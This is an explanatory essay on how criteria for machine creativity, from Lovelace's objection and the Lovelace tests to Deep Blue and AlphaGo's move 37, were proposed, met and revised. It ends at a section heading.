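# How the Criteria for Machine Creativity Changed as AI Systems Met Them

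## What creativity has been taken to mean

Machine creativity is the real or supposed ability of a computer program to produce things that deserve to be called creative. People argued about it before computers existed. They have proposed many conditions for a machine to count as creative. Programs have met a good number of these, and people have often rewritten the conditions afterwards.

Arguments about machine creativity usually start with Ada Lovelace. In 1843 Lovelace, an English mathematician, published a translation of an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. In the last of the notes she added, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

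Lovelace meant this as a caution. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new thing at first, then undervalue it when they find they expected too much. She also thought the engine might help science indirectly, because putting known truths into a form that a machine can work on would show them in a new light. Her claim was therefore narrower than its later reputation, since it concerned one machine and what its operators knew how to instruct it to do.

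The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing first replied that Lovelace had seen no evidence that the engine could learn or think for itself, but had not shown that it couldn't. The engine was also, in principle, a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did have this ability.

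Turing then replaced the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new" with the claim that it can never "take us by surprise". The first seemed to him too hard to judge, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. He preferred the second because experience could settle it. Machines often surprised him, though he admitted that this was largely because he worked out what to expect of them in a hurry and got it wrong.

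Turing expected critics to say that any surprise a machine gave him came from a creative mental act of his own and did the machine no credit. He replied that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. His more serious point was that people who think machines cannot surprise us falsely assume that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. Someone can know exactly how to tell a machine to carry out a procedure and have no idea what the procedure will produce. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden later made a similar reply in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). She conceded that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but argued that if programmers could tell it explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs.

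Turing replaced Lovelace's idea of originating with something an observer could check, and he expected the critic to shift from what the machine does to what goes on inside it. A few pages earlier, he had noticed the same habit in people who are told of a method by which a machine might do one of the things it supposedly cannot do. They remain unimpressed because the method must be mechanical and therefore strikes them as "really rather base". Half a century later, other researchers built a formal test, the Lovelace test, on Lovelace's remark.

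### The standard definition and Boden's version

Psychologists needed a definition for a different purpose, to study creative people. Many experimenters give no definition, but most psychologists who adopt one say that a creative thing is original and effective. Some write "novel" instead of "original", and "useful", "appropriate" or "valuable" instead of "effective". This is now known as the standard definition, after *The Standard Definition of Creativity*, a 2012 article in which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced its history. The article is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026).

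This definition of creativity requires both originality and usefulness. Kim and Runco give the examples of an airplane made of cinderblocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal. Immanuel Kant observed in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense".

Philosophers disagree about whether a creative thing must be effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) covers a long dispute over ingenious instruments of torture, which seem creative but are not good. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so a new torture device qualifies if it tortures well. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply with an elaborate device that kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer. They would still call it creative, even though it fails as torture. The dispute was not about machines, but it matters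 for them because whoever judges a program's work has to decide what the work is supposed to be effective for.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce thoughts or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She treats it as a matter of degree and thinks the useful question is how creative an idea is, and in what way, whereas most proposed criteria for machines give a yes or no answer.

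Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it. If a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her idea is creative in this sense, even though Shakespeare had it first. An idea is historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Such an idea is also new to the person who has it, so historical creativity is a special case of psychological creativity.

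Searching the record can show that an idea is new in history, but showing that it is new to its maker requires knowing what the maker had already encountered. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had been feeding her parts of the image in conversation. Both problems arise when a program that has learned from an enormous collection of text answers a person's detailed request. The idea may already have been in that text, or the person may have supplied most of it.

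Boden also separates three ways of arriving at a new idea, each with its own sort of surprise:

- **Combination** joins familiar ideas that people do not usually put together, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The result surprises because it was unlikely.
- **Exploration** works within an accepted set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds something there that nobody had noticed. English grammar lets a writer pile up adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used seven of them on Scrooge.
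- **Transformation** changes the rules. Chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring. Under the old rule the idea was impossible.

In 2009 Boden expected combination, the easiest kind of creativity for people, to be the hardest for computers, because no program had anything like an adult's stock of everyday knowledge. Large language models, trained on vast amounts of text, have since removed most of that obstacle. Transformation is a more demanding criterion, but it is hard to define. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes new things possible, so Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring a space of possibilities and transforming it. Somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial, and if they do so only after a machine has produced its result, the criterion has ruled out little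 in advance.

### Product, process and maker

People call products, processes and persons creative, and a criterion for creativity can be based on any of these. A product criterion concerns only the thing made. A process criterion concerns how it was made. A maker criterion concerns who or what made it, and might require that the maker be human or have intentions.

*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes an example from Gaut in which product, process and maker criteria give different results. Someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over a set of paints, which run together on a canvas into a beautiful and original painting. The painting is creative by a product criterion such as the standard definition, because it is original and works as a painting. It is not creative by a process criterion that requires skill or choice, because it came about by luck.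 It would still meet a process criterion that required only that nobody copied the result. It also meets a maker criterion that requires only a human being, but it would not if a cat had caused the same accident and produced the same painting.

Gaut himself concludes that the visitor was not creative. He and a number of other philosophers hold that a creative act must come from a conscious intention to make something, which Pearson and colleagues call the intentional agency condition. Neither the visitor nor the cat meets this condition. Generative AI has sharpened the dispute over whether creativity needs such an intention.

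Suppose a picture from an image generator is as original and beautiful as the spill. Unlike the spill, it is no accident, because the program fitted it to somebody's request, as Pearson and colleagues point out about such systems in general. But its maker is not human and, on their account, has no conscious intentions. Arguments against the spill that rest on the missing intention therefore apply to the picture too, but those that rest on luck do not.

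Scholars of creativity speak of four P's: person, process, product and "press", meaning the surroundings that act on the creator. Computing research on creativity has traditionally focused on the product, according to *Creativity and Machine Learning*, a survey by Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021). Product criteria are attractive because a judge can assess a poem without settling what happened inside the system that wrote it. For the same reason, a program can meet a product criterion while every question about its inner workings stays open.

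### Criteria, tests and proxies

Criteria, tests and proxies for creativity are easy to confuse. A criterion is a stated condition that something must meet to count as creative. A test is a procedure for checking whether something meets that condition. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know.

Researchers can use different proxies to test whether work meets the standard definition of creativity. In one test, which Kim and Runco describe, the proxy is the ratings of a panel of judges who have not conferred and were not trained by the researcher. In another, for mathematics exercises, a program compares each answer with a stored collection. An answer that exactly matches a stored one scores zero for originality, and the rest score by how rare or how different they are. The proxy here is distance from the collection. The choice of collection matters a good deal, because an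 answer that is new to a classroom may be centuries old in mathematics.

Kim and Runco also want a single number. If one simply adds originality to utility, the cinderblock airplane scores well on originality alone. They multiply instead, with weights:

$$C = U^{\alpha} \times O^{\beta}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $U$ is utility and $O$ is originality, each between 0 and 1. If either is zero, so is the creativity score $C$. With equal weights, something that scores 0.5 on both gets a creativity score of 0.5, whereas plain multiplication would give it 0.25.

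Kim and Runco then allow further factors, including intentionality, which they set to zero for anything purely the work of an AI. This makes the whole score zero, however original and useful the work and however small the weight on intentionality. They assign this zero rather than measure it, because they hold that algorithms lack creative intent, so the result restates their premise. They also present the score as a measure of products, separate from the processes behind them. But intention can't be judged from the product the way usefulness can, so adding it turns a criterion for products into one for makers.

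A revision is a change to the wording, level or scope of a criterion. Adding "surprising" to "original and effective" changes the wording. Requiring something to be new in history, rather than just new to its maker, raises the level. Admitting only human makers narrows the scope. A system meets a criterion if it satisfies the condition as it stood before any revision. Passing a test is evidence of this only to the extent that the test is a good proxy for the criterion. If a program gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring, its critics can fix the test without revising the criterion.

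In a published review of another scholar's essay on AI, Runco (2025) is unusually frank about why the definition was revised. He writes that once AI systems produced things that counted as original and effective, those who care about process concluded that the standard definition "must be too liberal" and needed replacing. This finds fault with the definition because AI met it, which is a poor reason. Runco also gives a better reason, which would hold even if there were no AI. A teacher who looks only at the work a student hands in will give a plagiarised assignment the top grade, though a rougher piece may contain far more of the student's own thinking. Gaut made a related point with the spilled paint example in 2010, well before image generators. However, psychologists applied the standard definition to human work for decades without finding that they had to add intention to it.

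The same vocabulary applies to danger. Several AI developers have written down levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. These levels are also criteria, with their own tests and proxies, and the companies have revised them as their models improved.

There are four questions to answer about each case. What did people ask for, and had they written it down before the system appeared? What did the system do? Did people afterwards change the criterion itself or only how they tested for it? What reason did they give, and would they have accepted it if a person had done what the system did?

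## The Lovelace test and its 2014 replacement

In 2001 the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Bello and Ferrucci turned Lovelace's remark into a formal test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They complained that people who built programs to pass the Turing test, the usual name for the imitation game, had ended up writing tricks and knew they were only fooling judges into believing that their systems had minds. They blamed the structure of the Turing test, which they thought was bound to "cultivate tricksters".

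The complaint fits the later case of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that made headlines in June 2014 for passing the Turing test. It posed as a Ukrainian teenager, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad English and its ignorance. Bringsjord told Vice that year that he was a huge fan of Turing but that the test was "indeed inadequate".

The 2001 test looks instead at what a system's designer knows about its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the conditions in full. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes if:

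1. A produces an output o.
2. A's producing o is the result of processes that A can repeat, and not of a fluke hardware error.
3. H cannot account for o by pointing to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions, and neither could anybody else with the same knowledge and resources.

The first condition does not require o to be original or good, though the standard definition of creativity requires both. Bringsjord filled this gap in a podcast interview, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), by saying that the system must keep producing things that "irresistibly imply" a highly creative agent. A sonnet that a programmer had typed in beforehand would not count.

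The second condition is a response to Turing, who had said that machines often surprised him. Bringsjord and colleagues replied that computers do unintended things because programmers are careless or hardware fails, and that neither amounts to originating anything. Their example, quoted at length in the blogger tra38's *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), is a factory robot that attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper because of a hardware fault or a bug. Some designers like the result and see it as the start of a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues thought it obvious that the robot deserves no credit. tra38 asks who does, since the designers neither had the idea nor built the prototype. The case resembles the spilled paint in the studio, which was also original and good and had no obvious author.

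The car example also shows that the second condition excludes less than it appears to. A hardware fault may never recur, but a software bug can make the robot repeat its mistake every time. The third condition disqualifies the bug, because a programmer who looks for it can find it and explain the misplaced tyre.

### Whether anything could pass

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who works on story-writing programs, objected that no system can pass the 2001 test. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) argues that anyone with the resources to build an artificial agent could also explain its output, given enough time. This includes learning systems, because their designer could work out what data would have led to the output.

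This objection relies on the designer having unlimited time, which the 2001 conditions do not address, and on a broad view of what counts as an explanation. Riedl's version of the third condition omits the clause about architecture, knowledge base and core functions, but even with that clause, the condition does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main objection to the Lovelace test concerns how detailed an explanation of a program's output must be. If it must be complete, a lot of ordinary software passes, because nobody can explain in complete detail why a long and complex program printed 3.16 rather than 3.17. If it is enough to say that the computer took an input, processed it and gave an answer, no computer passes, but people don't either, because the same can be said of them.

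According to Vice, Bringsjord thought the point of the test was that machines might never pass it. He said that engineers "know exactly what to expect from their system", and that if real intelligence involves free will, it is extremely hard to see how machines could manage it. His view of machines is coherent, but it makes for a poor test, because a test that every machine must fail can't distinguish a pocket calculator from a program that writes excellent novels.

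### Neural networks and what counts as an explanation

Neural networks made the question practical. Their makers choose the architecture, the training data and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, often billions of them. The makers usually cannot explain why those numbers led to one sentence rather than another, so on a literal reading of the third condition, such a network passes.

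*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) reaches part of this conclusion. It argues that generative models such as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, are closer to passing than older systems, which depended on experts to label their training examples. It adds that, to pass, a system must also be able to distinguish itself from others, especially its creator, and claim the product as its own. The 2001 test does not include this maker criterion, which was added when systems had begun to look capable of passing without it.

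In the second part of the interview, also published under Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, Bringsjord anticipates the argument from neural networks. He imagines its supporters pointing out that he calls these systems black boxes himself, and replies that people still know what function the network is approximating. Keeping a car in its lane, he says, is an extremely simple function, even if nobody can follow how the network came to compute it. He says much the same of the board game Go, which a simple algorithm could play perfectly with enough time. He thinks writing like the novelist Flannery O'Connor is different because nobody has an algorithm for that.

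Bringsjord's reply that people understand the task changes the condition. The 2001 wording concerns whether the designer can explain how the system produced its output, and a designer can understand a task without knowing how a network does it. The reply also works less well for large language models than for lane-keeping, since nobody can write down the function that turns a request for a story into a good story.

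Bringsjord conceded that deep learning meant the test needed updating. He said he would now appeal more rigorously to an "ideal observer" with complete knowledge of everything that had gone into the system, and the machine would pass only if this observer could not explain its output. This makes the test much harder to pass, because it is no longer enough for the real developers to be unable to explain it. An ideal observer who had every number in a network could replay its calculations step by step, but the 2001 test did not settle whether that would count as an explanation.

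He does not hold people to the same standard. To show that human creativity is unexplained, he says that no neuroscientist can tell us how John Updike came up with a page of *The Witches of Eastwick*. But neuroscientists know very little about what went on in Updike's brain. An ideal observer might explain the page, and then Updike would fail the test too.

When the interviewer, Robert Marks, asked what would convince him, Bringsjord chose a novel "of the right sort", provided he could check that nobody had stored it, or passages from it, in the machine. A machine could conceivably write such a novel, and he named this criterion before GPT-3 appeared. Its weakness is that the judge can decide what "of the right sort" means after reading the novel. Bringsjord also ruled out an easier criterion in advance. Marks suggested that AlphaGo, a program trained to play Go, would be creative if it could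 play checkers without further programming, but Bringsjord said that this would be problem-solving and fall short of "genuine origination".

### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl's replacement drops the designer's explanation altogether. In an interview with New Scientist (2014) he called the Turing test too easy and said that creativity should be the benchmark of humanlike intelligence. Research & Development World reported his complaint that the first Lovelace test had no clear or measurable parameters. Under his version, Lovelace 2.0, a system can pass even if its makers understand everything it does. One round goes like this:

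1. A human evaluator chooses a type of artifact, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints, which can be anything expressible in ordinary language.
2. A human referee, who should be an expert on that type of artifact, vetoes the request if it would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The system makes the artifact.
4. The evaluator decides whether it is a valid example of its type and meets all the constraints.

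One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Constraints like these make it hard for a system to find a ready-made answer. Surprise also plays a role again, because an evaluator who wants to expose the system will pick constraints they expect it to fail, and should be surprised if it succeeds.

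Riedl thinks the constraints also help against the Chinese Room argument, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. It is hard to see why they would, since the man could also follow a rulebook for writing stories about talking cats without understanding them.

Evaluators ignore aesthetic merit, and the artifact only has to be as good as one an unskilled person could make. Riedl thought the test was still demanding enough, because inventing even an amateur story takes common sense, planning and some understanding of what other people think and feel. By his account, no story generator of the time could pass. Most needed a person to describe the story's world beforehand.

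To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint, adds one more each round and stops when the system first fails. Riedl writes $n_i$ for the round at which the system first fails for evaluator $i$, and $H$ for the set of evaluators. He describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed and gives it as

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i}{|H|}$$

If a system first fails at rounds 4, 6 and 8 for three evaluators, the formula gives (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6. But the system passed only 3, 5 and 7 rounds, a mean of 5. The formula counts each failed round as a pass, and subtracting 1 from the result corrects this. The error doesn't change how systems rank, but a system that never passes a round still scores 1.

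A more serious weakness is that the score counts constraints without weighing their difficulty, which Riedl left to future work. Riedl also acknowledges that the test provides no threshold at which anyone could declare a system intelligent. Nobody can therefore raise the threshold after a machine reaches it, but sceptics also never have to concede anything because of a result.

### How current models handle many constraints

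Two experiments from 2026 come fairly close to Riedl's procedure, although both relied mainly on AI models as judges. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine models a writing task with 39 constraints, which a model had drawn up from features shared by two similar existing texts. Between 50 and 60 percent of these were so easy that a model met them without having seen them, so the number of constraints alone can be a poor measure of a task's difficulty. Sharma and colleagues had the model replace the easy ones with harder ones.

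In stories, GPT-5 Mini met 95 percent of the final constraints and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 92 percent. Sharma and colleagues then had a model summarise each story to a quarter of its length and checked the constraints again. The figures fell to 70 and 44 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that models often satisfy a constraint in a passing detail rather than in the main plot. Length explains much of the drop, at least for GPT-5 Mini. In a separate run, summaries of its stories still met 72 percent of the constraints, and stories it wrote short from the start met only 76 percent.

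Meeting 95 percent of the constraints also falls short of Riedl's test, which requires a system to satisfy the evaluator on every one. If a system met each constraint with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would meet all 39 only about 14 percent of the time. It would pass an average of between four and five rounds in Riedl's sequence. Most people would also miss some of the 39 constraints, so a referee might well veto the request. Sharma and colleagues could not afford to test the most expensive models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and those may do better.

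Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave six small, publicly downloadable models 160 writing tasks, with the requirements either all in one message or spread over five to nine. The models wrote a new version after each message. One task asks for a story about an android on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive, with an exact phrase to include and a set ending. The final stories met 85 percent of the requirements when these came all at once and 74 percent when they were spread out. Ratings for structure and coherence were also lower when the requirements were spread out, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.2.

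Singh and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to a story, it patches in new requirements when it should replan. Riedl does not say whether a system should start over each round or revise its last attempt, and these results suggest that the choice would affect its score.

They also had three volunteers rate 100 of the stories. The volunteers' originality ratings agreed barely more than they would by chance, with a reliability of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports Riedl's decision to leave such judgements out of his test.

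### A 2025 study under the same name

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, used the name for a different kind of experiment. In it, 46 Polish master's students with a background in cognitive science or computer science rated four pictures, two by AI and two by people, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then picked the AI picture in each of five pairs and judged three single pictures. Nearly all the AI pictures came from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator. Gajewska chose them from pictures OpenAI had posted online, so they were probably among the generator's best.

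With pairs, the students were right 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With single pictures they were right 46.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Only 22 percent recognised a picture of a melancholy puppy in a diner as AI work. The easiest pair was Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and a DALL-E 2 variation on it, which 93.5 percent got right, but anyone who knew the painting could have answered without judging the pictures.

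Gajewska writes that in both formats the machine deceived the judges at least 30 percent of the time, a figure taken from a prediction by Turing. In the pairs, however, the students were wrong only about 25 percent of the time.

The paper's table of results gives average ratings of 3.3 for the AI pictures and 3.2 for the human ones, but its discussion gives 3.4 and 3.3. The difference is not statistically significant either way. The study used only two pictures of each kind, so the averages are weak evidence about AI art in general. They also combine opposite results, since the students clearly preferred the AI picture in one matched pair (3.9 against 2.7) and the human one in the other (3.4 against 3.0).

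Gajewska says the design corresponds closely to Riedl's idea. But the students set no constraints, and nobody asked whether the makers of DALL-E 2 could explain its pictures. The experiment measures whether a machine's work can pass for a person's, which is the kind of test Bringsjord and colleagues had wanted to get away from.

### The timing of the revision

Riedl revised the test before any machine had passed it. As late as 2020, Marks told Mind Matters listeners that he had been watching the news for a system that could pass the 2001 version and had seen none. Riedl changed the test because nobody could use it, which would have been a good reason whatever machines could do. His version was also easier for machines to pass, since it replaced a condition he thought no system could meet with one that an unskilled person can. The changes proposed in 2020, an ideal observer and a sense of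 self, came after neural networks had provided systems that the original wording could apply to, and both would make the test harder to pass.

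## Chess, Go and the unexpected move

Both Lovelace tests need someone to judge an explanation or a story. Games don't, because the rules determine who has won, and for decades people treated chess as a criterion for machine intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did so in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. Programs might one day beat anyone at chess, he wrote, but "they will be programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He argued that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside whatever system one is working in, and he thought nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

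### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996, although it won the first game. It won the rematch in May 1997.

Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, following possible moves from the current position, the replies to them and the replies to those. No computer can search every line of play to the end of a chess game this way. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which makes more than $10^{123}$ possible sequences. Deep Blue therefore stopped after a limited number of moves and scored the positions it had reached with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the pieces each side has left. It then played the move that led to the best score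 it could expect against good replies.

IBM's team had put a lot of chess knowledge into the formula for judging positions, with the help of grandmasters. Kasparov came to think that this judgement, more than the speed, had beaten him, and the team agreed that it was the main improvement since 1996.

Still, Deep Blue could only play chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis considered Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved" even before the rematch.

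### What chess was worth afterwards

Hofstadter also changed his mind before the rematch. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realised it didn't. The Spokesman-Review reprinted the report as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but one could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". His book had treated chess as a creative endeavour on a level with composing music or writing literature, but he now ranked it below them.

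The evidence supports only one of Hofstadter's two revisions. A program that beats grandmasters but can't define checkmate shows that winning at chess is a poor proxy for general intelligence, so he was right to stop treating it as one. But it doesn't follow that chess is a lesser activity when people play it. His own comparison with flight counts against this, since people don't think less of a bird's flight because aeroplanes have fixed wings.

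Others disagreed about what Deep Blue had done. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. He pointed out that Deep Blue discarded useless lines of play, as people do, and said he would call this thinking. John Searle, the philosopher known for the Chinese Room argument, said Deep Blue's achievement mattered no more than the fact that a pocket calculator is better than us at sums.

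After the rematch, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), which agreed that the machine was too narrow to be intelligent. Deep Blue could not even talk about the game it had just won. But McDermott thought the popular complaint that it searched "blindly" was a fallacy, because any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from steps that are not themselves intelligent. The firing of a single neuron looks just as blind. Turing had noticed the same tendency to think less of an ability once its method turns out to be mechanical. McDermott also used the aeroplane comparison, but to the opposite effect from Hofstadter. He argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

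Davis had tried to rescue the prediction by arguing that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses. He added that the point would stand even if a later program beat people who did this, as one did the next year. By then the claim was about the value of abstract thought in general, so no chess result could count against it.

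### Why Go came next

In the 1996 report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested a computer that could fill in a tax return without triggering an audit, or one that could play Go, which became the next measure.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. Silver and colleagues estimated about 250 legal moves a turn and about 150 moves a game, which makes nearly $10^{360}$ sequences. Evaluating positions was a larger problem than the number of sequences. Chess is also too large to search to the end, but counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Go has "no good heuristic" for this, as Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, explained in Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. Programmers therefore could not write the formula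 that Deep Blue's method needed.

Strong Go players could judge positions but couldn't fully explain how. They called this ability intuition, so Go looked like a test of something more human than calculation. In 1997 the science writer George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that even a decent Go program would need the intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence". He wrote that a victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told him that such a victory might take a hundred years or more.

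It took less than twenty years. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 world titles, 4–1. The following month, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Johnson wrote of his old sentence, "That doesn't seem so true anymore." Hut said that he had been "way off".

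Johnson's criterion is an unusually clear example because he published it nearly two decades before a program met it, and then withdrew it himself. His reasons came partly from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that AlphaGo could not generalise even to Go with different rules and needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. The point about generality is a good one, and it was not invented to dismiss AlphaGo, because McDermott had made it about Deep Blue in 1997. So Johnson could have known, when he set the criterion, that a narrow program might meet it.

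### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, the program played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players usually choose the third line to secure territory and the fourth for influence over the centre. One commentator checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. According to Google, DeepMind's data put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000.

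The program combined search with neural networks that learned the judgement nobody could write down. Silver and colleagues describe the version that beat Fan Hui, and the one that played Lee worked on the same principles:

- **The policy network** estimated how likely a strong human player was to choose each legal move. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the move actually played 57 percent of the time.
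- **The value network** estimated who would win from a given position. A copy of the policy network had first improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the value network learned from 30 million positions in such games, each taken from a different game so that it could not simply memorise results.
- **The tree search** used both networks to explore possible continuations. It ran many simulated games from the current position, and at each step in a simulation it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

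$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the position, $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q$ is the average result of those tries. When a simulation reached a new position, the program scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It then updated $Q$ and $N$ for every move in that simulation. When the search ended, the program played the move it had tried most often.

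The term $u$ is a bonus for each move that shrinks every time the search tries that move. If one move has a probability of one half and another has one in 10,000, the search must try the first 4,999 times before its bonus falls to that of the untried second move, because 0.5 divided by 5,000 is 0.0001. An unlikely move is therefore rarely tried at first, but if the simulations through it turn out well, $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to it. In this way a program can play a move that its own model of human players rates as very improbable.

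In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, Lee said he had thought the program was a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He also said the program had shown that "moves humans may have thought are creative, were actually conventional". Lee was downgrading earlier human play, much as Hofstadter had downgraded chess, but Lee did so because he had seen something better in the same game.

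Lee Sedol called AlphaGo creative without conceding that it was the better player. After the last game he still thought it was not yet superior to humans, Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat*. That position did not last long, because the next year DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero beat the version he had played by 100 games to 0.

Players praised AlphaGo's move 37 because they would not have made it, but twenty years earlier Kasparov had admired a computer's move for seeming human. In the game he lost to Deep Blue in 1996, the computer gave up a pawn, and Kasparov (1996), in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", one he might have made himself.

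### Whether the move was creative

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, applied something very like the standard definition of creativity. He said in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that anyone can play an original move at random, but a move is creative only if it is also effective. Move 37 meets that product criterion, and it also meets Boden's requirement of surprise. The one in 10,000 figure is useful evidence of surprise because it came from a network trained before the game, so nobody could adjust it after seeing the result.

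In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina accepted that AlphaGo's play was new, surprising and valuable, then applied the harder standards psychologists use to decide whether an animal has solved a problem by insight. The animal should be able to try out a solution in its head before acting, and it should understand the world in general terms that carry over to new situations.

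Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its search tests moves in simulated games without committing to any of them, and it can reach moves that training never rewarded. It lacks the second ability. Its networks take in a standard board under one set of rules, and it can't cope with Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for holding all four corners. Human players adapt to such variants easily.

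Researchers have held animals to these standards too, so the standards were not set up to exclude machines. In 2002 a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like insight, but later work found that these crows make hooked tools in the wild, so she may have been following an inherited routine.

Halina credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, the most demanding of Boden's three kinds, because it changed how people think about Go. Go proverbs help people learn, but they can also stop them from seeing alternatives. One calls the second line "the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo found a successful sequence, now known as the giant crawl, that plays along it repeatedly. Pearson and colleagues cite her among commentators who credited AlphaGo with "big-C" creativity, the kind associated with great art and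 major scientific breakthroughs. Her claim is more limited, since it covers only Go and she denies that AlphaGo has insight.

The argument against calling move 37 creative is that AlphaGo had little freedom. DeepMind fixed the game and the goal, and the program could not replace winning with a more interesting aim. Every legal move, including move 37, was available to the search from the start, so on this view AlphaGo found a good option on a finite list.

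All of that is also true of Lee. He won the fourth game with move 78, which also had a one in 10,000 chance of being played, according to DeepMind's data. It was a legal move in the same game with the same goal, and Google called it innovative. If move 37 wasn't creative because the game was closed, then neither was move 78. Unlike AlphaGo, Lee can do many other things and chose to take up Go, but those are facts about the maker rather than the move.

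The move can fall under different kinds of creativity in Boden's scheme, depending on how one defines the conceptual space. If the space is the rules of Go, the move is exploration, because it broke none of them. Halina uses Boden's broader definition, in which a space is any disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Professional habits about the third and fourth lines are then part of the space, and breaking them can transform it. Exploration seems the better description of the move itself. The transformation took place among the players who later studied AlphaGo's games and dropped some of their proverbs. AlphaGo Zero makes the distinction clearer, because it learned from the rules alone and had no human conventions to overturn.

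### "Move 37" as a criterion for other fields

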